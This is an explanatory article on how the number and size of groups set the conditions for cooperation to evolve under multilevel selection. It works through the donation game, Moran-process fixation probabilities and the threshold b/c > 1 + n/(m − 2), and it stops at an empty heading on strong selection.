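# How the Number and Size of Groups Decide Whether Cooperation Can Evolve

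## Cooperation within groups and competition between them

Group selection is natural selection that works through differences between groups of organisms, in addition to differences between the organisms themselves. Biologists and mathematicians study it mostly to understand how helping can persist. An individual that uses its own resources to help its neighbours leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that takes the help and gives none, so helpers ought to disappear from any group that contains both. But a group full of helpers may grow faster, split more often or last longer than a group without any. Within-group selection (individuals in the same group reproducing, or being copied, at different rates) therefore works against helpers, while between-group selection (whole groups splitting, being copied or dying at different rates) works for them. Which effect is larger depends on how many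 groups there are, how many members each has and how strongly the groups compete, all of which can be counted or at least estimated.

Charles Darwin proposed an early version of the idea in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He imagined that a tribe in which somebody invented a better snare or weapon would grow, spread and supplant its neighbours, and he reasoned the same way about tribes whose members were ready to help one another. In 1945 the geneticist Sewall Wright described how chance alone can make a costly trait common in small groups with little exchange between them, and how those groups then send out more migrants. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards used group selection much more freely, as a general explanation of animal behaviour, but within four years John Maynard Smith and George C. Williams had turned most of their colleagues against it. *Multilevel selection analysis of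 a microbial social trait* identifies the flaw in Wynne-Edwards's reasoning: groups of cooperators may well be fitter, but a trait that costs its bearer loses out inside the group. Formal models revived the idea. In 1975 the biologist David Sloan Wilson published one in which selfish individuals win inside every group but lose overall, and in 1998 he and the philosopher Elliott Sober made the general case in *Unto Others*. Most behavioural biologists remain unconvinced, and many prefer to analyse the same effects in terms of kinship.

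### The donation game

The simplest model of costly help is the donation game. When two individuals meet, a cooperator bears a cost c to give the other a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector gives nothing and bears no cost. Two cooperators therefore end with b − c each, and two defectors with 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator ends with −c and the defector with b. This is a prisoner's dilemma in its simplest form, because an individual always gets exactly c more by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors.

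Evolutionary game theory treats these payoffs as reproductive success or, in its cultural version, as the likelihood that others will copy the behaviour. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) consider a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If x is the cooperators' share and c is the cost of cooperating, x changes at the rate −c·x(1 − x), so cooperation declines as long as both types are present. The benefit b does not affect this rate because cooperators and defectors receive help equally often. With a cost of 1, a population that starts out half cooperative is less than 5 percent cooperative after three units of time.

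Cooperators are at a greater disadvantage in small groups. A cooperator cannot receive its own help, so each defector has one more potential helper than each cooperator has. In a group of n members, cooperators therefore trail defectors by c + b/(n − 1). The second term is the part of the defectors' advantage that comes from the benefit, b. In a group of 100 it is about a hundredth of b and hardly matters, but in a pair it is the whole of b.

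### How cooperators can lose in every group and gain overall

Sober and Wilson use two groups of 100 to illustrate how cooperation can escape this problem, and Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, works through their arithmetic. An individual that neither gives nor receives help has 10 offspring. Each cooperator has 1 fewer offspring as a result of helping, and the other members of its group have 5 more in total. One group starts with 20 cooperators and the other with 80.

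| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Cooperators' share at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per defector | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Members afterwards | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Cooperators' share afterwards | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

A cooperator in the first group, for instance, has 19 other cooperators among 99 possible helpers, and so leaves 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 = 9.96 offspring. In both groups a defector leaves 1.05 more offspring than a cooperator, which is the c + b/(n − 1) from above, so the cooperators' share falls in each group. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 51.6 percent, because four out of five cooperators, but only one out of five defectors, live in the group where both types leave more offspring.

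This result depends on the groups starting with different numbers of cooperators. If each group starts with 50 and all the other numbers stay the same, the share of cooperators falls from 50 to 47.8 percent.

The outcome also depends on what happens to the two groups after the first round. If they stay separate, the cooperators' share keeps falling towards zero in each group. The share in the whole population is an average of the two, so it must also end at zero, even if it rose in the first round. Sober and Wilson avoid this by having the groups merge into one large population after each round and then form again with unequal shares of cooperators. Other models keep the groups separate and let the successful ones split.

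Gildenhuys accepts Sober and Wilson's arithmetic but objects to calling the result group selection, because their calculation never assigns a fitness to a group. Individuals breed, and the groups then dissolve without producing new groups. He would rather say that the effect of cooperation depends on its surroundings, since among cooperators it helps other cooperators to breed, while among defectors it mostly helps defectors. The objection seems fair for this example. It is much weaker where a group splits into two daughter groups that resemble it, because the rate of splitting is then a good measure of the group's fitness.

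### Chance, and the Moran process

In a population of a few dozen individuals, outcomes can differ greatly from the averages, which the table treats as certain. A cooperator may die early through bad luck, or a defector may happen to leave no offspring, and with so few individuals such accidents do not cancel out. Drift is the change in a type's share that comes from chance rather than from its payoff. (Physicists use the same word for the predictable part of the motion, which Traulsen and Hauert note as a source of confusion.) Drift acts on individuals within a group and on groups within a population, because a cooperative group can also be unlucky.

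The usual way to add chance to the model is the Moran process, in which the population has a fixed size N. At each step, one individual produces a copy of itself and one randomly chosen individual dies. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, also describe the process as imitation, without births or deaths. A random person reconsiders what they do, picks a "teacher" from the population, with more successful people more likely to be picked, and tries to imitate the teacher.

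Without mutation, the population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. The fixation probability is the chance that one individual's descendants take over the whole population. When payoffs do not affect reproduction, this probability is 1/N, called the neutral benchmark, because the whole population will eventually descend from just one of the N original individuals, and each is equally likely to be that ancestor.

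When payoffs do matter, the calculation runs through the ratio of backward to forward steps. Suppose there are j cooperators. Let γⱼ be the probability that the next step takes their number down to j − 1, divided by the probability that it goes up to j + 1. In the Moran process this is simply a defector's fitness divided by a cooperator's. The fixation probability of a single cooperator is then

ρ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …),

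where the last term is the product of all N − 1 ratios. If every ratio is 1, the denominator is N and the neutral benchmark comes back. If defectors are fitter, the ratios exceed 1, the denominator grows and ρ falls below 1/N.

How far it falls depends on how much the game matters to reproduction compared with everything else in an individual's life. Traulsen and Hauert write fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff. At w = 0 the game is irrelevant and only drift remains; at w = 1 the game is all there is. (Sober and Wilson's baseline of 10 offspring corresponds to a w of about 0.09.) Weak selection is the assumption that w is small, and most of the simple formulas in this field depend on it. For one cooperator among N − 1 defectors it gives

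ρ ≈ 1/N − (w/2N) × [(N − 1)c + b].

In a group of ten with b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a neutral individual would take over with a probability of 10 percent. The probability is about 9.3 percent for a single cooperator among nine defectors and about 10.7 percent for a single defector among nine cooperators. Although defection is the better strategy, a lone cooperator takes over nearly as often as a neutral individual would, because the outcome depends mostly on drift when the group is small and selection is weak.

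For the approximation to hold, w must be small relative to the population size, N. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* states the condition as w × N going to zero. With w at 0.01 and N at 1,000, the approximation gives a negative probability. The exact formula gives roughly one in two million, against a neutral benchmark of one in a thousand. The same payoffs that barely affect a cooperator's chances in a group of ten nearly eliminate them in a population of a thousand. Traulsen and Hauert show the effect of size in simulations of a game where one strategy always does better. With 100 individuals, repeated runs soon scatter widely, while with 10,000 they stay in a narrow band around the predicted path.

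*Universality of weak selection* (2010) found that, when selection is weak, the first correction to the neutral fixation probability has the same form under different rules for who reproduces and who dies. The choice of the Moran process therefore matters little in a well-mixed population. The same paper warns that this may not hold in structured populations, which include populations divided into groups.

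### What it means for selection to favour cooperation

Theorists usually summarise their results as a threshold ratio, the smallest b/c at which selection favours cooperation. In a divided population, that ratio depends on the number and size of the groups. The literature uses "favours" with more than one meaning, and a threshold derived under one meaning does not apply under another.

In finite populations, the most common test is whether a single cooperator does better than chance: selection favours cooperation if ρ is greater than 1/N. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, applied this test to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can use tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then do whatever the partner did last). A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors cannot spread in an infinite population, but in a finite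 one its ρ can exceed 1/N if the same two players meet often enough. With the standard payoffs and weak selection, they need more than 10.5 rounds on average in a population of three, more than 6.75 in a population of four, and more than 3 in a very large one. Cooperators in the donation game, who help everybody unconditionally, have a ρ below 1/N at every population size, so only the division into groups could make selection favour them.

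A stricter-sounding test compares how easily a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors with how easily a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. When mutation is rare, the population nearly always consists of only one type, and it spends more than half of its time in the cooperative state if cooperators take over more easily. In the group of ten above, a single cooperator has a 9.3 percent chance of taking over and a single defector has a 10.7 percent chance, so the population would spend about 46 percent of its time in the cooperative state.

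The two tests agree for the donation game in one well-mixed group under weak selection, because selection lowers the cooperator's chance of taking over by as much as it raises the defector's. They can disagree in games where each type does best among its own kind. Traulsen and Hauert describe a range of such games in which one type is more likely to take over than the other, but both chances are below 1/N because each type is bad at invading the other.

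Cooperation can pass either test and still be unlikely to win. In a population of 100, a cooperator with a fixation probability of 1.1 percent passes the first test, but its line dies out 989 times in 1,000.

The continuum model assumes infinitely many, infinitely large groups. It has no drift, and a single cooperator is a zero share of the population, so a fixation probability has no meaning. Theorists instead use a differential equation to follow the distribution of groups (what share are a tenth cooperative, what share are half cooperative, and so on) and ask whether cooperation persists forever or dwindles to nothing. Cooperation persists only if between-group selection is strong enough relative to within-group selection. This relative strength is often written λ, and its threshold can depend on how common almost fully cooperative groups were at the start.

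Persisting is also a weaker outcome than taking over. An infinite population can stay mixed indefinitely, but a finite one without mutation cannot. Traulsen and Hauert note, however, that where selection maintains a mixture, the time until one type vanishes grows exponentially with population size. Defectors may even help cooperators persist. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* analyses a two-level model in which groups with more cooperators survive better but cheaters reproduce faster within them, and finds conditions under which the cooperators' long-term survival depends on the presence of cheaters.

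## Setting up the model: what counts as a group and how groups reproduce

Two populations can have the same maximum group size, n, and the same number of groups, m, but very different threshold ratios if their groups form, reproduce or die in different ways. Fog (2026), in *Simulation of group selection models*, simulated altruism in a range of set-ups, including islands on which whole groups die out, territories with moving borders, and "haystacks", where a few founders breed for some generations before the whole population mixes. Altruists took over in some parts of the parameter range and egoists in others. Fog concludes that the conditions altruists need are unlikely in humans and in most animals that live in groups. Choosing a set-up for convenience may therefore determine whether altruism evolves in the model.

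In the donation game, a group is the set of individuals who can help one another and who compete with one another for places. If the ten families of a hamlet help only one another, the hamlet is the group, even if the census counts the whole parish as one unit.

### Temporary groups and lasting groups

Some groups last for only part of a life cycle. Caterpillars that hatch on the same leaf feed together, then turn into moths and mate with moths from elsewhere. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* notes that in many models, groups dissolve after a period of growth and reassemble at random, rather than splitting or dying out. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* uses a typical version, in which m × n individuals form m groups of n at random in every generation and their offspring return to a common pool. An ant nest or a village, by contrast, keeps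 most of its descendants and may eventually produce a daughter group.

Random reassembly removes most of the differences between groups each time. If 200 individuals, half of them cooperators, form two groups of 100 at random, one group will typically have 46 or 47 cooperators and the other 53 or 54. A split of 20 and 80, as in Sober and Wilson's example, would almost never occur.

These small differences don't help cooperators on average either. A cooperator has 99 other cooperators among its 199 possible groupmates and a defector has 100, so a cooperator's average payoff is lower by c + b/199, the same as if all 200 lived in one group. If groups form at random in every generation and help goes only to others, cooperators do worse on average no matter how large b is relative to c.

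Temporary groups can still favour cooperation if relatives tend to end up together, or if each group lasts for several generations before mixing, because a cooperative founder's descendants then mostly help one another. The number of generations between mixings therefore also needs to be measured, and *The role of the ecological scaffold* varies it in simulations for this reason. Applying a threshold for lasting groups to groups that reshuffle every generation can make cooperation look favoured when selection is removing it. Applying a threshold for reshuffled groups to lasting ones leaves out the differences that lasting groups build up over many generations.

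### How a new group gets its members

Lasting groups can reproduce by splitting. *The Gossip Paradox* (2020), which simulates gene sharing among bacteria, uses the simplest rule. Each member of the splitting group has a 50 percent chance of moving, and those that move replace another group chosen at random.

Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, use an adjustable form of this rule that they introduced in 2024. If the parent group has k members of some type, the number that go to the first daughter group has a mean of k/2 and a variance of r²k/4. Setting r = 1 is equivalent to assigning each member to a daughter group by a coin toss, while r = 0 produces two half-size copies of the parent. The variance between the daughters grows with r², at least while r is small.

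The coin tosses make the daughter groups differ because they rarely divide both types evenly. If a share p of the parent's n members cooperates, the share in a daughter group typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a half-cooperative parent, this is 16 percentage points if the parent has ten members, 5 points if it has 100 and half a point if it has 10,000. One daughter usually ends up more cooperative than the parent and the other less, and between-group selection can act on this difference.

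When a very small group splits, the two types can separate completely. This happens in one of eight splits with two cooperators and two defectors, and in one of 512 with five of each. A purely cooperative daughter group is then safe from within-group selection until a defector arises by mutation or arrives from elsewhere.

In some models, such as Akdeniz and van Veelen's in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, the chosen group instead produces an identical copy of itself. This is reasonable if a new group adopts all the habits of an existing one, or if groups are so large that a split hardly changes their composition. But copying can only make existing compositions more or less common, so if half the members of every group cooperate, replacing one group with a copy of another changes nothing.

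When groups copy themselves exactly, new differences between them have to come from chance births and deaths inside groups, or from mutation and migration. Infinitely large groups have no chance variation in births and deaths, which is why the starting mix of groups can matter in the continuum model. If small groups actually reproduce by splitting, modeling them with exact copying leaves out much of the variation between groups and makes cooperation look harder to evolve than it is. In the simulations by Ispolatov and colleagues, splitting groups more randomly led to more cooperation.

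A group can also begin when a few founders settle an empty site. How much groups differ then depends on the number of founders, not the size of the full-grown group. Ten founders drawn at random from a pool in which half the individuals cooperate give the same typical deviation of 16 points, even if the group later grows to a million. If each group has a single founder, every group starts out uniform. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* points out that complex multicellular organisms, such as animals and plants, have evolved only in lineages that develop clonally. The standard explanation is that a body descended from one cell contains little genetic variation, so its cells have little to compete over.

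What happens to a failed group's members also matters. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection works best when whole groups die and no survivors breed in other groups. If the defectors from a failed group join a neighboring group, counting the empty site as a group death overstates between-group selection.

### Whether the number of groups can fall

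Most simple models hold the number of groups, m, constant by removing one group whenever another reproduces. This assumption suits groups that live in territories or hosts that newcomers fill almost as soon as they become empty, but it rules out extinction of the whole population.

*The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* models groups with n places each, whose members multiply until all the places are filled. Cheaters (the paper's word for defectors) multiply up to four times as fast as cooperators. A full group then splits at random if the environment has room for another group. At each time step, one group dies with probability μ, however many groups there are. With μ = 0.7, an average group's risk of dying per step is 3.5 percent when there are 20 groups and 1 percent when there are 70. Cooperators make their own group less likely to be the one that dies.

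A population of few groups therefore tends to shrink, which raises the risk for each remaining group. The paper derives an approximate minimum number of groups above which a population of a single type will probably grow:

minimum number of groups = 2μHn² / ((n − 1)v),

where v is the speed at which individuals multiply (1 for cooperators, up to 4 for cheaters) and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). For groups of ten and μ = 0.7, cooperators need about 44 groups and the fastest cheaters about 11. Larger groups take longer to fill, so they need to be more numerous. Doubling n to 20 raises the cooperators' minimum to about 105.

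In one set of simulations, the population started with ten purely cooperative groups and ten groups of cheaters, in an environment with room for 70 groups. Twenty groups are too few for cooperators to survive on their own, but the cheaters multiplied fast enough to fill the environment, which lowered the risk of death for every group. The cooperative groups were then numerous enough to survive, and they replaced the cheaters because they were less likely to die. This required both strong protection by cooperators and fast reproduction by cheaters. With strong protection alone, the population died out.

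In another case, with groups of 20, μ = 0.5 and room for 45 groups, the cooperative groups displaced the cheaters, and the entire population then collapsed. By the formula, cooperators need about 75 groups to last, while cheaters need only about 19 and so could have survived.

These results depend on the assumption that cooperation protects one group at another's expense. When the researchers let cooperation prevent group deaths outright, cooperators no longer needed cheaters. They acknowledge that a constant number of group deaths is an extreme case, but they expect the risk per group to fall as the number of groups rises wherever predators or physical damage reach only the edge of a population.

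Their simulation of a bacterial biofilm, in which cells die only at the surface, supports this. Single cells that produced no binding material founded a lasting film in 72 of 100 attempts, compared with 19 of 100 for cells that produced it. Yet when a producer arose by mutation in an established film of non-producers, its descendants took over in 99 of 100 runs.

If the number of groups, m, is fixed and groups rarely die, whether cooperation prevents deaths or only shifts them does not affect which type wins. A threshold from a model with fixed m can therefore show which type selection favours, but only if the population survives.

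In some populations, the number of groups, m, depends on how groups reproduce. *Altruists Proliferate Even at a Selective Disadvantage within Their Own Niche* simulates colonists that keep founding new sites. The poor environment has 10 to 20 sites and the rich one has thousands, though the chance of founding a site is only three times as high in the rich one. If the founding rate is changing, a count of groups from a single year may therefore be a poor guide to m.

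### Whether group size can change

*DyPy* (2020), a software library for simulating games, keeps every group at exactly n members. Each birth in a group comes with a death in the same group, so cooperation cannot make the group larger. The modeller has to specify separately how much more often a cooperative group reproduces. This fits groups with a fixed number of places, such as teams or nests.

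Discover's *Cooperation and multilevel selection* describes a model of Nowak's in which groups grow. When a group outgrows its limit, it splits with a small probability q; otherwise one member dies. With ten groups of at most 20 members, the population can vary between 10 and 200. Members of cooperative groups reproduce faster, so these groups fill up sooner and split more often. Adding a separate group advantage would therefore count the benefit of cooperation twice. In *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*, groups split at a basic rate plus an amount proportional to their size.

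Changing group size can also maintain cooperation through a separate mechanism, if contributors get back part of what they give. Suppose that in a public goods game each contributor pays 1 into a common pot, which triples and is shared equally among all n members of the group. A contributor gets back 3/n of its own payment. In a group of ten this is 0.3, so contributing loses it 0.7. In a pair it is 1.5, so contributing gains it 0.5, whatever its partner does.

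If groups full of defectors produce few offspring and shrink, they eventually become small enough that contributors do better than defectors. Contributors then spread within the group and the group grows, but once it has more than three members, defectors do better again. This cycle can keep contributors in the population without kinship or reciprocity. If a model fixes group size at ten, perhaps because ten is the average, the cycle cannot occur.

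The donation game has no such cycle, because an individual always does better by defecting, however small the group. Whether fluctuating group size helps cooperators in this way therefore depends on who receives the benefit, so it helps to establish this before choosing the game.

### How often groups reproduce

The remaining choice is how often groups split relative to how quickly one type takes over inside a group. If groups split rarely, nearly every group consists of only cooperators or only defectors by the time it splits. The calculation then has two simpler parts: the takeover inside one group and the competition between uniform groups. Nowak's model assumes rare splitting by keeping q very small.

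The Moran process gives a rough estimate of how long a new type takes to spread through a group. In a group of constant size n, if the descendants of one neutral individual take over, they do so after n(n − 1) births on average, which is 90 births in a group of ten and 9,900 in a group of 100. If a group reproduces once every 1,000 births among its members, groups of ten will usually be uniform and groups of 100 will usually still be mixed after a new type appears, so the same formula for rare splitting cannot be used for both.

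In *DyPy*, each time step is either a group event or an individual event, and in one example a group event has a probability of 0.2. If every event were a single birth, a group would have, on average, only four births among its members for each time it reproduced. That is far too few for one type to take over a group of ten, so it would be wrong to assume that each group contains only one type. Fast splitting also changes the threshold for cooperation to evolve.

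The time scale also affects what "weak" selection means. Ispolatov and colleagues use a selection strength as low as 0.0001 per birth, but each member has about 1,000 births between group events. By their formula, a group in which half the members cooperate fully and the rest not at all loses about 2.5 percentage points of cooperation in that time. Splitting a group of 100 by coin toss shifts cooperation by about 5 points, so the two effects are of similar size. But their simulation treats change inside groups as deterministic. With 100 members and 1,000 births each, random drift alone would probably make a real group uniform long before it split.

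### What to write down before calculating

| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| n | The size at which a group splits, or its fixed size. If a few founders start each group, record their number too. |
| m | The number of groups that compete for the same places, and whether it can fall. |
| b and c | The benefit to another member and the cost to the cooperator, in the same units. If a cooperator gets back part of its own benefit, deduct that part from the cost. |
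| Rate of group births | The number of births among a group's members for each time the group reproduces, to compare with n(n − 1). |
| Strength of within-group selection | How much payoffs change an individual's reproduction (w), and how many births occur between group births. |
| Strength of between-group selection | How much more often a fully cooperative group reproduces, or how much less often it dies, than a group of defectors. If groups split when full, this follows from b, c and w. |

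## Calculating the threshold for a given number and size of groups

For lasting groups that grow, split when full and compete for a fixed number of places, the threshold ratio can follow from n and m alone. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, derived it from a very simple model of such groups. If groups rarely split and selection is weak, a lone cooperator is more likely than a neutral individual to take over the whole population when

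b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

With ten groups of ten, for example, the benefit must be more than 2.25 times the cost. The derivation uses the fixation probability of the Moran process twice, once for individuals in a group and once for groups in the population.

### The splitting model

The population consists of m groups with between one and n members each. Everyone plays the donation game with the other members of their group, and their average payoff determines their fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, and fitter individuals are more likely to be chosen. The offspring joins its parent's group. If the group then has more than n members, it splits in two with a small probability q, and otherwise one of its members dies at random. Whenever a group splits, a randomly chosen group disappears, so the number of groups stays at m.

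Cooperative groups split more often in this model only because their members reproduce faster. With b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, each member of an all-cooperator group has a fitness of 1.03, compared with 0.99 in an all-defector group. The cooperative group therefore has about 4 percent more births, and each birth in a full group may cause it to split. *Analytical Results for Individual and Group Selection of Any Intensity* (Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak, 2008) emphasises that selection between groups emerges here even though only individuals have payoffs and reproduce.

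### Why rare splitting makes the problem solvable

In general, this model is hard to solve because a group can split while it contains any mix of cooperators and defectors. If q is very small, one type almost always takes over a group before it splits. Both daughter groups then contain only that type, and they stay that way without mutation or migration. Most groups are also full most of the time, so the population size is close to nm.

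For a single cooperator to take over a population of defectors, its descendants must first replace the n − 1 defectors in their own group. The resulting cooperative group must then take over the population by replacing the other m − 1 groups, which consist of defectors. Each step is a Moran process, with individuals competing in the first and whole groups in the second. The overall fixation probability, ρ, is the product of the probabilities of the two steps.

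A full group has 1/q births on average before it splits, so splitting counts as rare only if 1/q is well above the n(n − 1) births of a typical neutral takeover. In simulations reported by Traulsen and colleagues, more frequent splitting helps cooperators, so the formula will tend to overestimate the threshold when splitting is not rare.

### The two fixation probabilities

Each group is a small well-mixed population, so the weak-selection formula given earlier for a single population applies inside it. A lone cooperator takes over its group of n with probability

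φ ≈ (1/n) × {1 − (w/2)[(n − 1)c + b]}.

The contest between groups is simpler because groups don't play the game with one another. A member of a cooperative group always has a payoff of b − c and a member of a defector group always has 0, however many groups of each kind there are. At every step, the ratio of a defector group's fitness to a cooperative group's is therefore about 1 − w(b − c). The denominator of the fixation probability, 1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + …, now has m terms. The first contains none of these ratios and the last contains m − 1, so the average is (m − 1)/2 ratios per term, and the denominator is about m × {1 − (w/2)(m − 1)(b − c)}. A single cooperative group therefore has a probability of

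Φ ≈ (1/m) × {1 + (w/2)(m − 1)(b − c)}

of replacing all the others. Multiplying the two probabilities and dropping the tiny terms in w² gives

ρ ≈ (1/nm) × {1 + (w/2)[(m − 1)(b − c) − (n − 1)c − b]}.

The neutral benchmark for the whole population is 1/(nm). A lone cooperator beats it if the expression in square brackets is positive, that is, if

(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b.

The left side is what cooperators gain from competition between groups, and the right side is what they lose inside their own group. The right side equals nc + (b − c), so subtracting b − c from both sides leaves (m − 2)(b − c) > nc. Dividing by (m − 2)c gives the threshold.

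For ten groups of ten with b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the lone cooperator has a 9.3 percent chance of taking over its group, as in the single group of ten considered earlier. The cooperative group then has an 11.9 percent chance of taking over the population, compared with 10 percent for a neutral one. The product of the two probabilities is 1.11 percent, slightly above the benchmark of 1 percent, so selection favours cooperation, as the formula predicts for b/c = 5.

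A lone defector in a population of cooperators has a 0.89 percent probability of taking over, which is below the benchmark by about as much as a lone cooperator's probability is above it. The two tests of whether selection favours cooperation therefore give the same threshold for the donation game under weak selection, as they do in a single well-mixed group.

### Why the formula has m − 2

Many readers will know the result in a shorter form, b/c > 1 + n/m. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives both versions and obtains the short one by assuming that there are many groups. With few groups the difference is large, as the thresholds for groups of ten show:

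| Number of groups, m | Exact threshold, 1 + n/(m − 2) | Short form, 1 + n/m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no ratio is high enough | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.56 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.1 |

The short formula requires b/c to exceed 1 + n/m, while the exact formula requires it to exceed 1 + n/(m − 2). With three groups of ten, the short threshold is about 4.3 and the exact one is 11, so a benefit of six times the cost passes the first but is far too small for cooperation to evolve. The amount by which b/c must exceed 1 is m/(m − 2) times as large in the exact formula as in the short one. Whatever the group size, it is three times as large with three groups, 25 percent larger with ten groups and 2 percent larger with 100.

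The same caution applies to Nowak's shortcut for turning the two contests into one game. It multiplies the payoffs of the game inside groups by n and the payoffs of whole groups by m, then adds them. In the combined game, a cooperator that meets a cooperator gets (n + m)(b − c), while a defector that meets a cooperator gets nb. Cooperating is better if b/c is above 1 + n/m, and the same condition holds against a defector. Nowak states the shortcut for large n and m, where it gives a quick answer. With three groups of ten and a b/c of 6, it would wrongly indicate that selection favours cooperation.

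The 2 in the exact formula comes from two effects, each of which subtracts 1 from m. First, a cooperative group has to replace only the m − 1 other groups. Second, a cooperator can't receive its own help, so cooperators inside the group lose b on top of their costs of (n − 1)c. This extra loss cancels the gain from one of the m − 1 group replacements and leaves a further loss of c, which turns (n − 1)c into nc.

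With two groups, there is only one replacement, and cooperators gain b − c from it. They have already lost b + (n − 1)c inside their own group, which is always more. Raising b doesn't help because it increases the gain and the loss equally.

### When a cooperator shares in its own gift

The threshold changes if a cooperator receives part of the benefit it produces. Suppose each member pays c to produce a benefit b, which all n members, including the giver, share equally. Defectors are then ahead by only c inside a group, because both types receive the same share of everything produced. Cooperators lose (n − 1)c inside their group, still gain (m − 1)(b − c) between groups, and need

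b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 1).

For groups of ten, the threshold is now 10 with two groups, 5.5 with three, 3.25 with five and 2 with ten. Cooperation is now possible even with two groups, if b is more than n times c. But the giver's own share of the benefit is then more than c, so contributing is in the individual's own interest and there is no longer a dilemma. With three or more groups, selection can favour contributing even when it is still a sacrifice.

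This formula is equivalent to the original but accounts for the giver's own share differently. Suppose there are five groups of ten, and a contribution costs 1 and produces 3.25, which is the new threshold. The giver gets back 0.325, so its net cost is 0.675, and the other nine members receive 2.925 between them. Dividing 2.925 by 0.675 gives 4.33, the threshold for five groups of ten in the table. The term m − 2 is correct when the giver's share is subtracted from both the cost and the benefit, and m − 1 is correct when it is subtracted from neither. Subtracting the share and then using m − 1 would count it twice.

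*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) uses the version with a shared gift in an appendix to its preprint. The appendix correctly describes the contest between groups with a product of m − 1 equal factors, but prints the result with m − 2, and the error carries over into the threshold. With equally strong selection at both levels, the printed formula amounts to 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 2) for the donation game. For five groups of ten, this gives 4 instead of 3.25, and for two groups it wrongly gives no threshold.

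### Dividing a fixed population

Group size and the number of groups often change together, for example when groups merge or when a fixed population divides into smaller units. If the total population is N, then n = N/m, and the threshold in the original model becomes 1 + N/[m(m − 2)]. For 120 individuals:

| Number of groups | Members per group | Threshold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | none |
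| 3 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | 30 | 16 |
| 6 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.33 |
| 30 | 4 | 1.14 |

Dividing the population into more, smaller groups helps cooperators in two ways, because there are more groups to win against and fewer defectors to overcome in each. Going from ten groups to 20 reduces the amount by which b/c must exceed 1 from 1.5 to 0.33, a factor of 4.5. Mergers have the opposite effect, which grows as the number of groups falls. If 20 groups merge in pairs, the threshold rises from 1.33 to 2.5. If the resulting ten groups then merge in pairs, it rises to 9.

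It is also possible to start from a known b/c and ask how many groups cooperation needs. Solving the condition for m gives

m > 1 + √(1 + N/(b/c − 1)).

For 120 individuals and a b/c of 3, m must be above 8.8. Eight groups of 15 are too few because their threshold is 3.5, but ten groups of 12 are enough. If the number of groups is fixed, their size n must be less than (m − 2)(b/c − 1). With five groups and a b/c of 3, no group can have more than five members.

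These comparisons assume that groups rarely split, whatever the arrangement. With q = 0.005, that is a fair approximation for the groups of six, but many of the groups of 30 would still be mixed when they split, so their threshold of 16 would probably be too high.

### Games in which the tests disagree

In many prisoner's dilemmas, unlike the donation game, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does, and a single threshold may then not exist. Traulsen and colleagues give the general condition. Write R for the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a defector that meets a cooperator and S for the cooperator it meets. A lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if

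2(m − 2)(R − P) > n(T + P − R − S).

In the donation game, R − P is b − c and T + P − R − S is 2c, which gives the threshold 1 + n/(m − 2) again. If there are far more groups than members per group, the left side dominates, and cooperation can evolve as long as all-cooperator groups do better than all-defector groups. If groups are few and large, the outcome depends almost entirely on the game played within them.

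This condition compares the two types' chances of taking over with each other, not with the neutral benchmark. Take a game with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in eight groups of eight. Both sides of the condition then equal 24, so a lone cooperator and a lone defector are equally likely to take over. Under weak selection, both probabilities are about (1/64)(1 + w/2), which is above the neutral benchmark of 1/64.

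Selection can favour each type's invasion of the other because a defector's advantage grows with the number of cooperators it can exploit. In a group of eight with one cooperator, a defector's payoff is 1.57 higher than the cooperator's, and with seven cooperators and one defector the difference is 2.43. The early steps of an invasion matter most, because a new type is most likely to die out while it is still rare. A lone cooperator starts at its smallest disadvantage, while a lone defector starts at its largest advantage, so selection within the group helps the defector more than it hurts the cooperator. Selection between groups helps the cooperator as much as it hurts the defector. With eight groups, selection between groups is strong enough to raise a lone cooperator's chance of taking over above the benchmark, but not to lower a lone defector's chance below it.

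The range in which both a lone cooperator and a lone defector beat the benchmark is narrow. With the same payoffs and groups of eight, only the defector beats it if there are seven groups, and only the cooperator does if there are nine. But in such games, "selection favours cooperation" can be true even when a lone defector does as well as a lone cooperator. If mutations are rare, the eight groups of eight would spend about half their time as all cooperators and half as all defectors.

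### What changes when selection is strong

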